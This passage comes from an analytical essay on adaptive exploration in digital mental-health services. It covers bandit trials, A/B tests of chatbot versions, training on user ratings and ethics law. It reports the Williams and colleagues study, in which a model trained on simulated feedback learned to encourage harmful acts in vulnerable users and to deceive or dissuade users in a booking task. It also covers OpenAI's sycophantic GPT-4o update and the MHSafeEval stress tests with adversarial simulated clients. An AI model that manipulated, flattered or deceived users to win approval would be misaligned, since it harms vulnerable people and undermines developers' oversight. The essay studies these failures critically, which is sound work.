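where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in them. In Vibe Up's severe group, physical activity had 79 students and the control had 29. Equal allocation would have given each about 87 and made the comparison about 30% less uncertain. Put differently, an equal trial with half as many severely distressed students would have measured this effect about as precisely.

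Adaptive allocation compares two groups more precisely when it assigns many people to both. The comparison between physical activity and mindfulness was about 11% less uncertain than it would have been with equal allocation. This suits a service that has already decided to offer a programme and only needs to choose which one. It is less suitable when a service still needs to know whether its programmes work or do harm, because both questions require a decent comparison group.

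In the moderate group, mindfulness beat the control by 0.47 standard deviations. Sleep hygiene had an effect of the same size in the mild group, where it counted as significant. With only 27 moderately distressed students in the control arm, the mindfulness result wasn't significant. Equal allocation would have put about 110 students in each arm and would probably have confirmed an effect of that size. The trial therefore doesn't show that these programmes are ineffective for moderately distressed students. Newby and colleagues acknowledge that the small control group and strict significance thresholds reduced the trial's power.

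The Vibe Up researchers also calculate that a trial with fixed allocation would have needed 1,752 students, compared with their 1,282. That isn't a fair comparison, because 1,752 students would give a fixed trial good statistical power in all three severity groups, and Vibe Up didn't have good power in the moderate group.

The algorithm's choices also depend on earlier luck. If an arm's first few students do badly by chance, the algorithm assigns fewer people to it, and its average stays too low. Newby and colleagues correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to people who were unlikely to be assigned to the arm they received. A handful of people can therefore largely determine the small control arm's result. The method also requires that each student could have been assigned to any arm, but the protocol's rule always assigns students with the same score to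 the same arm. The team presumably either calculated the probabilities over broader groups or changed the rule.

Having more users doesn't always solve the problem. In one simulation by Kumar and colleagues, the rationale helped only users in a good mood. With 1,000 users, random assignment detected the separate effect of mood on ratings every time, while Thompson sampling detected it 47% of the time, only slightly more often than the 41% with 100 users. Thompson sampling matched messages to moods, which made their effects hard to separate. When there was no difference between the messages, Thompson sampling falsely detected one 7% of the time with 1,000 users, compared with 4% for random assignment.

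A designer can limit the loss of precision by reserving a share of users for the control group. If Vibe Up had reserved a fifth of its severely distressed students, the control group would have had about 70 of them instead of 29. With the extra 41 taken from the mindfulness group, the comparison between physical activity and the control would have been about 24% less uncertain. But those 41 students would have spent two weeks recording their mood before they could use the programmes.

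### Ratings from one user in five

The Mental Health America system made smaller choices for about as many people. Kumar and colleagues recruited 1,100 users through an advert on the organisation's website, and the system sent them messages two or three times a week for eight weeks. Each message was equally likely to be chosen by contextual Thompson sampling or by plain random assignment. The system updated the algorithm every five minutes.

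Everyone received messages from both methods, so this design allows a fair comparison between them but can't show whether either one reduces depression or anxiety. Kumar and colleagues report no clinical outcomes.

In total, 230 people rated 813 of the 8,521 assignments, or 9.54%. Nearly four fifths of the users never rated a message, so the algorithm learned what to send them from other people's ratings.

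Messages chosen by Thompson sampling got better ratings. On the original 1-to-5 scale, the gain was about 0.3 points for choosing whether to include a web link and about 0.1 for choosing whether to include a rationale. The gain for rationales is small enough to be due to chance. The gain for links looks more reliable, but it came from repeated ratings by a small number of people, so the real uncertainty is larger than the published error margins.

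The cause of the gain for links is also unclear. Messages with links got better ratings than those without, but Thompson sampling included a link in only 57% of rated messages, compared with 50% under random assignment. The extra links explain less than a tenth of the gain. The rest could come from sending links to the people who wanted them, as a contextual algorithm is meant to do, or from differences in who happened to reply.

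The deployment also shows that chance results early on can mislead an algorithm outside a simulation. In the first month, messages without a link got slightly better ratings, so in the second month the algorithm sent some users that version, which later turned out worse. It corrected this in the third and fourth months. Such a mistake hardly matters when it only concerns web links, but users had only eight weeks in the programme, so most would have left before the algorithm corrected it.

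### Learning from step counts

DIAMANTE has the most favourable result for a learning algorithm. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its 24-week use by people with diabetes and depressive symptoms. Participants' average depression score was 10.9, about the same as in StayWell. The team planned for 276 people, recruited 195 during the pandemic and analysed 168.

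Each day, the algorithm chose one of five options for feedback on the previous day's steps, one of four options for motivation, and one of four time periods. The feedback and motivation options each included "no message". The algorithm used contextual Thompson sampling to try to raise the next day's step count, and it started with no prior data. The random arm got messages chosen at random from the same set, and the control arm got only a weekly question about mood.

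According to the trial's statistical model, daily steps rose over the 24 weeks by 606 in the adaptive arm (19%), 136 in the control arm and 59 in the random arm. The adaptive arm's trend was significantly steeper than either of the others. There are several reasons to doubt that better choices by the algorithm explain all of this:

- The adaptive arm started lower. By the same model, it went from about 3,200 steps to 3,800, the control arm from 3,480 to 3,620 and the random arm from 3,700 to 3,760. As in StayWell, the arms ended close together.
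- The model allows people to differ in how much they walk, but not in how fast their walking changes. It therefore treats the many days from each person as more independent evidence about the trend than they are, which probably makes the error margins too narrow.
- The adaptive arm got more messages. The algorithm left out the motivational message on 9% of days and the feedback on 6%, whereas random choice left them out on 24% and 20% of days. More messages, rather than better ones, may have produced part of the gain.
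- The advantage over the other arms was clear only among the 63 people recruited from San Francisco clinics. Among the 105 recruited online, the adaptive arm's trend didn't differ significantly from the others.

Unlike StayWell's algorithm, this one clearly moved away from choosing messages at random. It sent more messages about the benefits of walking and about places to walk, and fewer meant to build confidence. It had better data, since phones counted steps automatically and a typical participant was missing data for only 20 of 168 days. It also used age, sex and depression scores as context, which suggests that it learned across people instead of starting over with each one.

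The reward still doesn't include mood. On about a fifth of days, people in the adaptive arm got a message saying whether they had reached their goal, for example "Yesterday, you did not reach your goal". If such a message made a depressed person feel worse but walk further, the algorithm would count it as a success. Aguilera and colleagues report neither depression scores at the end of the trial nor adverse events, so their results don't show whether this happened.

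### What random messages cost these users

The random arms provide better evidence about exploration than the adaptive ones, because a random arm never stops exploring. In StayWell's random arm, 377 people received randomly chosen tips for 60 days. Their depression scores improved by 0.16 points less than those of people who got no tips, with a margin of error from 0.9 points less to 0.6 points more. In DIAMANTE, step counts in the random arm still rose slightly. So exploring among tips that people had written and checked beforehand doesn't seem to have harmed the average user much. A service with a menu of tips like StayWell's could reasonably use these results to justify exploring in the same way.

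Exploration would be much harder to justify with sicker users. Vibe Up gave students at every level of distress the same three programmes, and the difference between the best and worst programme was 2.1 points in the mild group, 2.3 in the moderate group and 9.0 in the severe group. A mildly distressed student therefore lost little by getting the wrong programme, but the 61 severely distressed students who got sleep hygiene improved by about half as much as those who got physical activity.

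Average scores also don't show how many people got worse. In StayWell, depression fell by about 2.5 to 3 points in each arm, but the standard deviation of the change was nearly 5 points. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the people in every arm finished with a higher depression score. Many of them would have got worse anyway. Finding out whether the algorithm made more people worse would require comparing how many got substantially worse in each arm, which Arévalo Avalos and colleagues don't report.

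### Why the lack of reported harm doesn't transfer

The four trials made exploration fairly safe before the algorithm chose anything. Their safety measures varied a good deal:

| Trial | Whom the team excluded for safety | What happened at a sign of danger |
|---|---|---|
| StayWell | Nobody, on the basis of symptoms | Keyword alert, then a staff member within 24 hours |
| Vibe Up | People with many suicidal thoughts, psychosis or bipolar disorder, or unable to exercise safely | Offer of a call from a clinician, and links to crisis services |
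| Mental Health America | Kumar and colleagues describe no exclusions | Keyword rules, then an automatic text with crisis resources |
| DIAMANTE | People who couldn't walk or were pregnant | The trial report describes no procedure |

Vibe Up had the most thorough safety arrangements. Huckvale and colleagues describe a team of clinical psychologists on call, a register of safety responses sent to the ethics committee every year, and an independent board that could recommend stopping the trial. But the app told students that nobody actively monitored what they wrote about their feelings. The protocol set up a system to log adverse events, but the main text of the trial's results doesn't report how many there were.

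These measures didn't restrict what the algorithms could choose. None of the four trials tested conservative exploration or gave its algorithm fewer options for people at higher risk. Vibe Up's algorithm could still assign a severely distressed student to the control arm in the last mini-trial. The trials therefore provide no evidence about whether the mathematical safeguards would protect anyone in practice.

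A service that explored riskier actions couldn't rely on these results, because the worst options in the trials were mostly useless rather than dangerous. An unsuitable breathing tip wastes a minute, but an exercise that asks a traumatised person to revisit a memory may help a great deal or may set off a crisis. Data on breathing tips wouldn't show how often each happens.

The trials were too small to rule out rare harm even from the actions they did test. If none of the 61 severely distressed students on sleep hygiene had a crisis, a crisis rate of up to 5% would still be plausible for similar students, by the rule of three.

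These algorithms could also be too slow to respond to a crisis. Vibe Up's algorithm assigned a programme using a distress score that was two weeks old when the programme began, and it received the result two weeks after that. This delay was reasonable for distress that lasts for weeks, but a suicidal crisis could have ended, or the person could have died, before the algorithm registered it.

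## Does the problem change when a chatbot writes its own replies?

In the four trials, people drew up a list of options before any algorithm chose among them. A chatbot built on a large language model has no such list. It writes a word or part of a word at a time, usually picking each one at random, with likelier words picked more often. A reply with 50 places where either of two words would do has $2^{50}$ possible versions, about a million billion. The action is the whole reply, so nearly every action is one that nobody has tried before.

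A chatbot that writes its own replies has too many possible actions for rules and safeguards that treat each one separately. UCB1 starts by trying every action once, so it would never get past that stage, and clinicians can't approve every possible reply. A language model can still learn because training that makes one reply more likely also makes similar replies more likely, including replies to other users. A few hundred ratings can therefore change how the chatbot treats everyone who writes something similar.

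Some designers still use a fixed set of options for part of the decision. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* describes a learner that explores a fixed set of therapy strategies with simulated help-seekers. A language model then writes replies that follow the chosen strategies, people review and filter them, and the team trains a chatbot on the result. No real user receives an exploratory choice. But the finished chatbot writes free text, so the learner's penalty for unsafe strategies influences the chatbot's training without limiting what it can write. The learner also saw each simulated person's correct risk level, which a live chatbot has to infer.

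### Where untried replies come from

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its chatbot, ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This is exploration, but no user has to see the responses.

When a new version looks promising and has passed the safety checks, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side replies users prefer, and how much people use the chatbot. In bandit terms, each version is an arm consisting of a complete policy. If a new version is better for most users but worse for suicidal ones, the company can't withdraw only the bad message, as StayWell could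 have.

Developers can also train on the ratings users give in ordinary conversations. Random variation in the replies then works as an experiment, even if no user is assigned to a test group.

| Source of variation | Who receives untried replies | Can simulated users take their place? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling replies during training | Nobody, if software or paid raters score them | Yes |
| Comparing versions on live users | Everyone who gets the new version | Only for screening out bad versions beforehand |
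| Training on users' ratings | Everyone whose conversations supply the ratings | Yes, but someone has to guess how real users would rate |

Suppose a chatbot encourages drinking in one of every 1,000 replies to people who say they are tempted to drink again. Among 10,000 such replies, about ten would encourage drinking. These replies do no harm in a simulation, but on a live service, about ten people trying to stay sober would read them.

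### When vulnerable users reward harmful replies

It would be worse if some of those ten people gave the reply a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to the users, another language model decided how they would rate the replies, and training favoured the replies they rated highly.

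In the therapy scenario, a user describes a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or committing violence, and the model replies once. Williams and colleagues generated 76,800 different openings. They call users "gameable" if a harmful reply can win their approval. The descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent.

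When every user was gameable, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the harmful behaviour. When only 2% were gameable, it learned to encourage those users and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say that the gameable users were gullible.

Simple arithmetic shows how rare behaviour can take over so quickly. If each round of training multiplies the odds of a certain kind of reply by five, then after $k$ rounds

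$$\text{odds}_k=5^k\times\text{odds}_0$$

If each round of training multiplies the odds of a reply by five, a reply that starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches 38% after four rounds and 76% after five. The factor of five is invented, but any constant factor above one produces the same kind of growth. In the study, random sampling was enough to find such replies, without an optimism bonus or any other device for seeking out new behaviour.

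This result is the opposite of the one in the simulation by Kumar and colleagues, where telling the algorithm the user's mood protected low-mood users. That worked because those users' ratings fell when a message hurt them. In the therapy scenario, vulnerable users give the harmful reply a better rating, so information about who is vulnerable helps the model harm them.

Such a model would probably look like an improvement in an A/B test. If the share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 40% to 90% among the gameable 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the overall share rises by one percentage point.

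Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter worked reliably. In a ticket-booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from telling users that a failed booking had gone through, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

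Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) didn't reveal the problem either. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored the same on them as it had before training. To find the harmful replies, a developer would have to test the model on the kinds of conversation it was trained on.

Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to reward encouragement, so the study shows what training does if some people rate this way, but not how many people do. The models are also old and small by current standards, although larger ones, up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the experiment on real people in distress would be hard to justify. I would still treat the study as a strong reason not to train a support chatbot directly on its users' approval, because the remedy takes little effort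 and the failure is hard to see.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

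The GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's account is an early assessment, and the company hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

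Tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI had therefore used the same kind of feedback in training the model and in approving it. An A/B test can't catch a fault in the reward if it measures success in the same way as the reward does.

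By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and may let volunteers try some versions first.

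### How many people at risk a live test reaches

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap. These conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in the measurement method can change the figures a lot.

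OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimate of the share at risk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the earlier estimate to that user count and gets more than 1.35 million people a week.

At that rate, an A/B test that gives a new version to 100,000 people for a week would include about 150 with signs of suicidal planning. Suppose the old version responds badly to 1% of such people and the new one to 2%. In groups of this size, the expected number of bad responses would be 1.5 with the old version and 3 with the new one, far too few to tell the versions apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the test would need about 2,300 people at risk in each group, or about 1.5 million users per version. A company as large as OpenAI could run such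 a test, but it would have to give thousands of suicidal people a version that might be worse for them.

A test would also have to judge the conversations themselves, because usage can mislead as badly as ratings. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT, in conversations that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Her therapist didn't know she was suicidal. NPR's report doesn't suggest that an experiment affected her, but a test that counted heavy use as success would have recorded hers as a good outcome.

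A developer could keep people who show signs of risk out of A/B tests and leave their ratings out of training. Suppose a detector catches 80% of people at risk and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, it would correctly flag 1,200, miss 300 and wrongly flag about 2,000 others. Most of the flags would be false alarms, but this hardly matters because the only effect is that 2,000 people keep the old version for a while.

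Exclusion has two drawbacks. First, as with barred messages, the test provides no evidence about the people most at risk, who all receive the new version at launch, when there is no longer a comparison group. Second, the new version may be safer. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards and an improved model reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%. On difficult examples, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. These are the company's own figures, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. But if the figures are roughly right, leaving at-risk people on the old version would have hurt them.

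It is probably better for clinicians to compare how the old and new versions of the chatbot reply to the same difficult messages before anyone at risk uses the new one. If the new version's replies are clearly better, the developer can move people at risk onto it in stages and keep checking their conversations.

### What guardrails did in a small trial

A developer can also restrict what a language model receives and what it may send. Woebot Health, which makes a mental-health chatbot, tested this in October 2023. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 160 adults. For two weeks, 81 used a version with generated text and 79 used one that followed fixed rules. The study excluded people who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year.

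The generative version still led users through set exercises, such as challenging a negative thought. Each message passed through several checks:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user meant to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the language model never received the message, and the app offered a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier sent off-topic messages back to the exercise.
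3. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.
4. Software screened the model's reply for harmful content, banned words and incorrect formatting before the user saw it.

The first check was the closest to a hard bar because the system could not generate a reply to a flagged message. A quarter of the people in the generative group and 17% of the other group triggered it at least once, even though the trial had excluded people at highest risk. As with StayWell's keyword alerts, these figures don't measure how many messages the classifier missed.

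The team later reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke its rules. Four were undesirable in other ways. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish, and the fourth told a user who felt hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That reply passed because it contained no diagnosis, advice or offensive language, but it could harm someone with a drinking problem. Finding no rule violations is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

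No serious adverse events occurred, and no adverse events were related to the app. By the rule of three, up to 0.14% of replies could still break the rules, and up to about 4% of similar users could have a serious adverse event. One benefit to weigh against these risks was accuracy. The generative version described users' problems correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the version with fixed rules, though users were about equally satisfied with both. All the authors worked for Woebot Health, and the trial was too small to compare the groups reliably.

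The language model didn't learn from users during the trial. The exploration consisted of randomly assigning people to one of two versions, much as in a product A/B test, but with an ethics board's approval, informed consent and a plan for stopping.

### Searching for harm with simulated clients

Before the trial, Woebot's team tested its chatbot by playing 42 invented users and found no violations. Software can test a much wider range of conversations. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to play a client and another to play the counsellor. The client follows one of 58 psychological profiles, and each conversation lasts up to ten turns.

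The search covers 28 kinds of harm, which combine seven categories, such as blaming the client or making them dependent, with four counsellor roles, from starting the harm to passively allowing it. A judge, also a language model, rates each conversation's severity from 1 to 5. If the score is below 2, the software changes the client's approach and tries again, up to five times. It saves the worst conversation of each kind, so it keeps looking for new failures instead of repeating the easiest one. This works like a novelty bonus, which is useful here because no real person is in the conversation.

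Lee and colleagues tested eight models, whose failure rates ranged from 53% to 87% on the opening attempts and from 91% to 99.7% after the full search. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused far more often than the others but still failed in 97% of cases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the multi-turn conversation cut the failure rate from 98% to 16%. Checking replies one at a time, as Woebot's reviewers did, could therefore miss much of the harm that builds up over a conversation.

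The simulated clients were trying to provoke failures, and a score of 2 is a low bar, so these percentages don't mean that nearly every counselling session with a chatbot is dangerous. In one example that scored 2, a client says that overdoses aren't really dangerous, and the counsellor asks why they feel that way without correcting them. The search also stops once it reaches a score of 2, so it may miss more serious failures that would come later. Lee and colleagues left out the largest models because of the cost.

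OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes mental-health tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. Such tests could replace some exploration with real users, since a developer can reject a failing version before any user sees it.

Passing MHSafeEval is harder to interpret than failing it, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the client, revises the client's approach and judges the result, and so can miss the same harm at all three steps. Lee and colleagues report strong agreement between the judge and human raters, but the raters agreed least with each other about cases in which a counsellor quietly lets harm happen.

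A simulated client also exists only during the conversation, so it can't show whether a reply would later lead someone to lose sleep, stop seeing friends or attempt suicide, or whether a reply that looks risky would have helped. The search doesn't show how often real users would run into the failures it finds, because it picks the clients most likely to cause them. OpenAI similarly distinguishes its offline tests, which are close to a worst case, from measurements on live users, which can show how common a problem is and how people's behaviour changes. A version that passes every simulation will therefore still be untested on people, and its first users should be people a clinician can reach if it goes wrong.

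## What should an ethics review require before a live system explores?

A university ethics committee had to approve the Vibe Up trial before its algorithm could assign any students. By contrast, a company that tests support messages on its own customers may not need any approval. The rules depend on who funds the work, what the developer claims the product does, and where its users live.

### What US research law asks for

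The main US law is the Common Rule, a policy on research with people that about 20 federal agencies share. Its current text, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people. The board has to find, among other things, that:

- the design keeps risks to a minimum and doesn't expose anyone unnecessarily
- the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge
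- the choice of participants is fair
- researchers will get informed consent
- there is adequate monitoring of the data for safety, where appropriate
- the study has additional safeguards if participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence.

The board weighs only the risks that come from the research, not those of treatment people would have received anyway. If 2% of a service's users get much worse in a month on its standard messages, and the plausible worst case with new messages is 3%, the board weighs the extra percentage point. To work this out, it needs to know how people do on the baseline policy, which conservative exploration also requires.

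The rule lists children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged as examples of vulnerable people. Because these are only examples, a board can add people with depression or suicidal thoughts. Many of StayWell's users had trouble meeting basic needs and might qualify on economic grounds alone. Other parts of the regulations set out detailed protections for children and prisoners but not for adults with impaired capacity, so each board has to decide what "additional safeguards" means for those adults.

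A study that involves no more than "minimal risk" can get a quicker review or permission to skip consent. The eCFR text defines minimal risk as no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations, but it doesn't specify whose daily life. If a board used a suicidal person's daily life as the standard, a study could expose the people in most danger to the most risk and still count as minimal risk. The daily life of a healthy person is a much safer standard.

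### Helsinki and the European Union

The Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known international code for medical research. Many ethics committees work from it, though it isn't itself a law. The World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024) announced the latest version after a 30-month revision. The new text says that vulnerability can depend on circumstances and change over time, which fits people whose risk state can change overnight.

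Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, as first adopted, lets companies test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024). These are systems in listed areas such as biometrics, education and employment, and a service that sends support messages doesn't obviously belong to any of them. Article 61, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, requires people to agree freely beforehand, after getting clear and concise information about the aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause.

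The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop systems under an authority's supervision. But WilmerHale notes that processing personal data in a sandbox must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. An algorithm that uses a user's mood rating to pick her next message makes such a decision, so live exploration probably doesn't fit in a sandbox.

A support service is more likely to count as high-risk because it is a medical device, for example if its maker says it treats depression. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that a political agreement in May 2026 kept such devices under the high-risk rules. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, the European Commission's guidance on testing them, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), treats a clinical investigation under device law as Article 60 testing in most cases.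 The company can then follow the device rules without meeting all of the AI Act's requirements at that stage.

Most of those requirements don't apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit some requirements where product law protects people at least as well, with details due by August 2027. For now, most of the requirements that apply in Europe come from device law and national rules on research ethics.

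### Koko and the gap in the rules

The Common Rule applies only to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so a private company that pays for its own experiment may never come under it. Even some government research was outside the rule until recently. AmeriCorps' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024) records that this national-service agency did not take part when others adopted the rule in 1991, and brought its own research under it only in November 2024.

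The best-known case is Koko, an online peer-support service where people describe a problem and other users answer. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help draft replies to about 4,000 people. The person replying could edit GPT-3's draft or send it. Morris said that people rated these messages higher than those humans wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko soon withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped to write them.

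Critics took that remark as an admission that people in distress hadn't known a bot was involved. They objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable users without informed consent or an ethics review. Morris answered that he had worded his announcement badly, that users had opted in, and that the messages carried a note about the bot's part in writing them. He also said the work would have been exempt from the consent rules.

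Even if the Common Rule had applied, Koko's test might not have counted as research. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Koko compared two ways of writing replies and published what it found, which looks like research, but Koko could say it was only testing a feature.

The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" fits best. It covers adults who agree in advance to something brief, harmless and unlikely to have lasting bad effects, such as an online game or a puzzle. If users opted in, as Morris says, Koko met the condition about agreement. But nobody knew whether machine-drafted replies were harmless to someone in despair, and any system that explores has the same problem with the actions it tries.

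Koko couldn't easily have claimed a waiver of consent either. A review board may grant one only if, among other conditions, the research involves minimal risk and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. If Koko did tell people about the bot, as Morris says, then telling them was practicable.

An ethics board could have settled most of this beforehand by looking at the screens users saw. Koko had a reasonable defence, but it was judging its own conduct. Morris reported ratings and response times, which can't show whether anyone got worse.

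Companies can choose to have an outside review, as Woebot Health did for its trial of generated text, but many products apparently get much less scrutiny. Arnautovska and Milton write that most digital mental-health programmes are freely available in app stores without proper evidence that they are safe or effective. When Taher and colleagues looked up the programmes in their review, they found six available to users or patients. For all six, they found information on who the programme was and wasn't suitable for, but no sign of continuing safety review.

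The definition of research leaves another gap, which can affect even a federally funded clinic. A clinic that runs a bandit only to improve its own messages can argue that this isn't research because it isn't trying to produce generalisable knowledge. Its users face the same risk whether or not anyone publishes the results. An ethics board would do better to review any system that sometimes picks an action partly to learn from it.

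### Device rules and laws on therapy chatbots

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate research at some companies that the Common Rule doesn't cover. Its research regulations apply to clinical investigations of products it regulates, whoever funds them. An older report from HHS, the US health department, calls these regulations the FDA's equivalent of the Common Rule. They cover a support service if it is a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker says it is for. An app that claims to treat depression is likely to be a medical device, while one that claims to help people relax usually isn't, even if the same people download both for the same reasons.

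In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental-health devices based on generative AI. The agency had not authorised any by then.

Several US states passed laws on therapy chatbots in 2025. Illinois went furthest in August, when it banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed professionals there may still use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks. Nevada restricted AI systems presented as providing mental-health care, and Utah required mental-health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human.

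These laws mainly regulate who or what may provide therapy, and what users must be told. They don't require a company to get an ethics board's approval before its algorithm tries something new on a user. The Illinois ban also doesn't cover peer support or self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy, so it might not apply to a service like Koko or StayWell. A chatbot that learns how to conduct therapy sessions would break the law however carefully it explored.

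### Is it fairer to shift people towards what looks better?

A board that reviews a learning system has to decide whether to allow response-adaptive randomisation, in which the algorithm raises people's chances of getting the options that have done better so far. Huckvale and colleagues list the arguments for it in their protocol for Vibe Up. Such a trial may need fewer people and reach an answer sooner, and it can stop futile treatments early and show which treatment suits whom. They also made benefit to the students in the trial one of the algorithm's two goals.

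If the results so far strongly favour one programme, it seems morally wrong to choose the next severely distressed student's programme at random.

Critics reply that adaptive allocation undermines equipoise, the real uncertainty among experts that normally justifies assigning people at random. They argue that when an algorithm assigns 80% of people to programme A, the evidence already appears to favour A, so the other 20% are given a programme that is expected to be worse.

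Alex John London (2018) defends the practice in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*. He thinks critics are wrong to treat the trial as one person with one set of beliefs. He compares it to a community of fully informed experts who disagree. As evidence accumulates, more of them come to favour A, and more patients get A. When 80% of patients get A, the other 20% receive what a fifth of these experts would still recommend, so nobody gets a treatment that every informed expert has rejected.

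In *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?* (2015), Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman argue against the claim that outcome-adaptive allocation benefits participants in trials with two arms. Equal groups are the most efficient way to compare two treatments, so a trial with unequal groups needs more people to reach the same answer.

In a hypothetical trial, one message helps 60% of people and the other helps 40%. With 100 people in each group, 100 people in total aren't helped. If four fifths of participants get the better message from the start, the trial needs about 313 people to estimate the difference between the messages just as precisely. Only about 63 of them get the worse message, but about 138 aren't helped.

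That comparison is slightly biased against the unequal trial, because the extra 113 people would be using the service anyway. Even if they got the better message after an equal trial ended, the equal design would help seven or eight fewer of the 313 people than the unequal one. This assumes that the unequal design favoured the better message from the first day, which a real algorithm can't do.

But people outside the trial may be waiting for its result. If the trial enrols 50 people a month, the unequal version takes just over two months longer. Suppose that other services reach 1,000 new people a month, and that half of them get the worse message until the trial reports. About 225 fewer of those people are helped because of the delay.

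The better design depends on who will use the result. A service choosing among breathing tips for its own users has little reason to keep the groups equal, but a trial whose results other services will follow should protect its comparison group, which Vibe Up did not do.

London's defence is also weaker for a learning algorithm than for his community of experts, because the algorithm's prior and reward determine what share of users gets each message. In the earlier example with overconfident clinicians, the first user had a 0.98 probability of getting the worse message, before any data had been collected. A system that is rewarded for clicks could send most people a message that no expert would prefer. A service that wants to rely on London's argument should have clinicians regularly review the evidence, including symptoms, and confirm that informed people could still disagree about which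 message is better.

Guaranteeing each option a minimum probability of being chosen, such as ADAPT's 10%, is defensible only while it is unclear which option is better. The protocol should specify what evidence will be enough to remove an option altogether.

### Should people with suicidal thoughts be left out?

Most research teams answer yes, as Vibe Up's did for students with many suicidal thoughts.

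The case for screening out suicidal people is strong when an algorithm is exploring, because a suicide attempt can't be undone and a small team may have nobody available to respond overnight. Much of what the system learns will benefit later users, so a suicidal person would be taking a risk largely for others, at a time when they may be least able to weigh it. Some people will hide their suicidal thoughts to get into a trial, so it should have crisis cover for everyone as well as screening.

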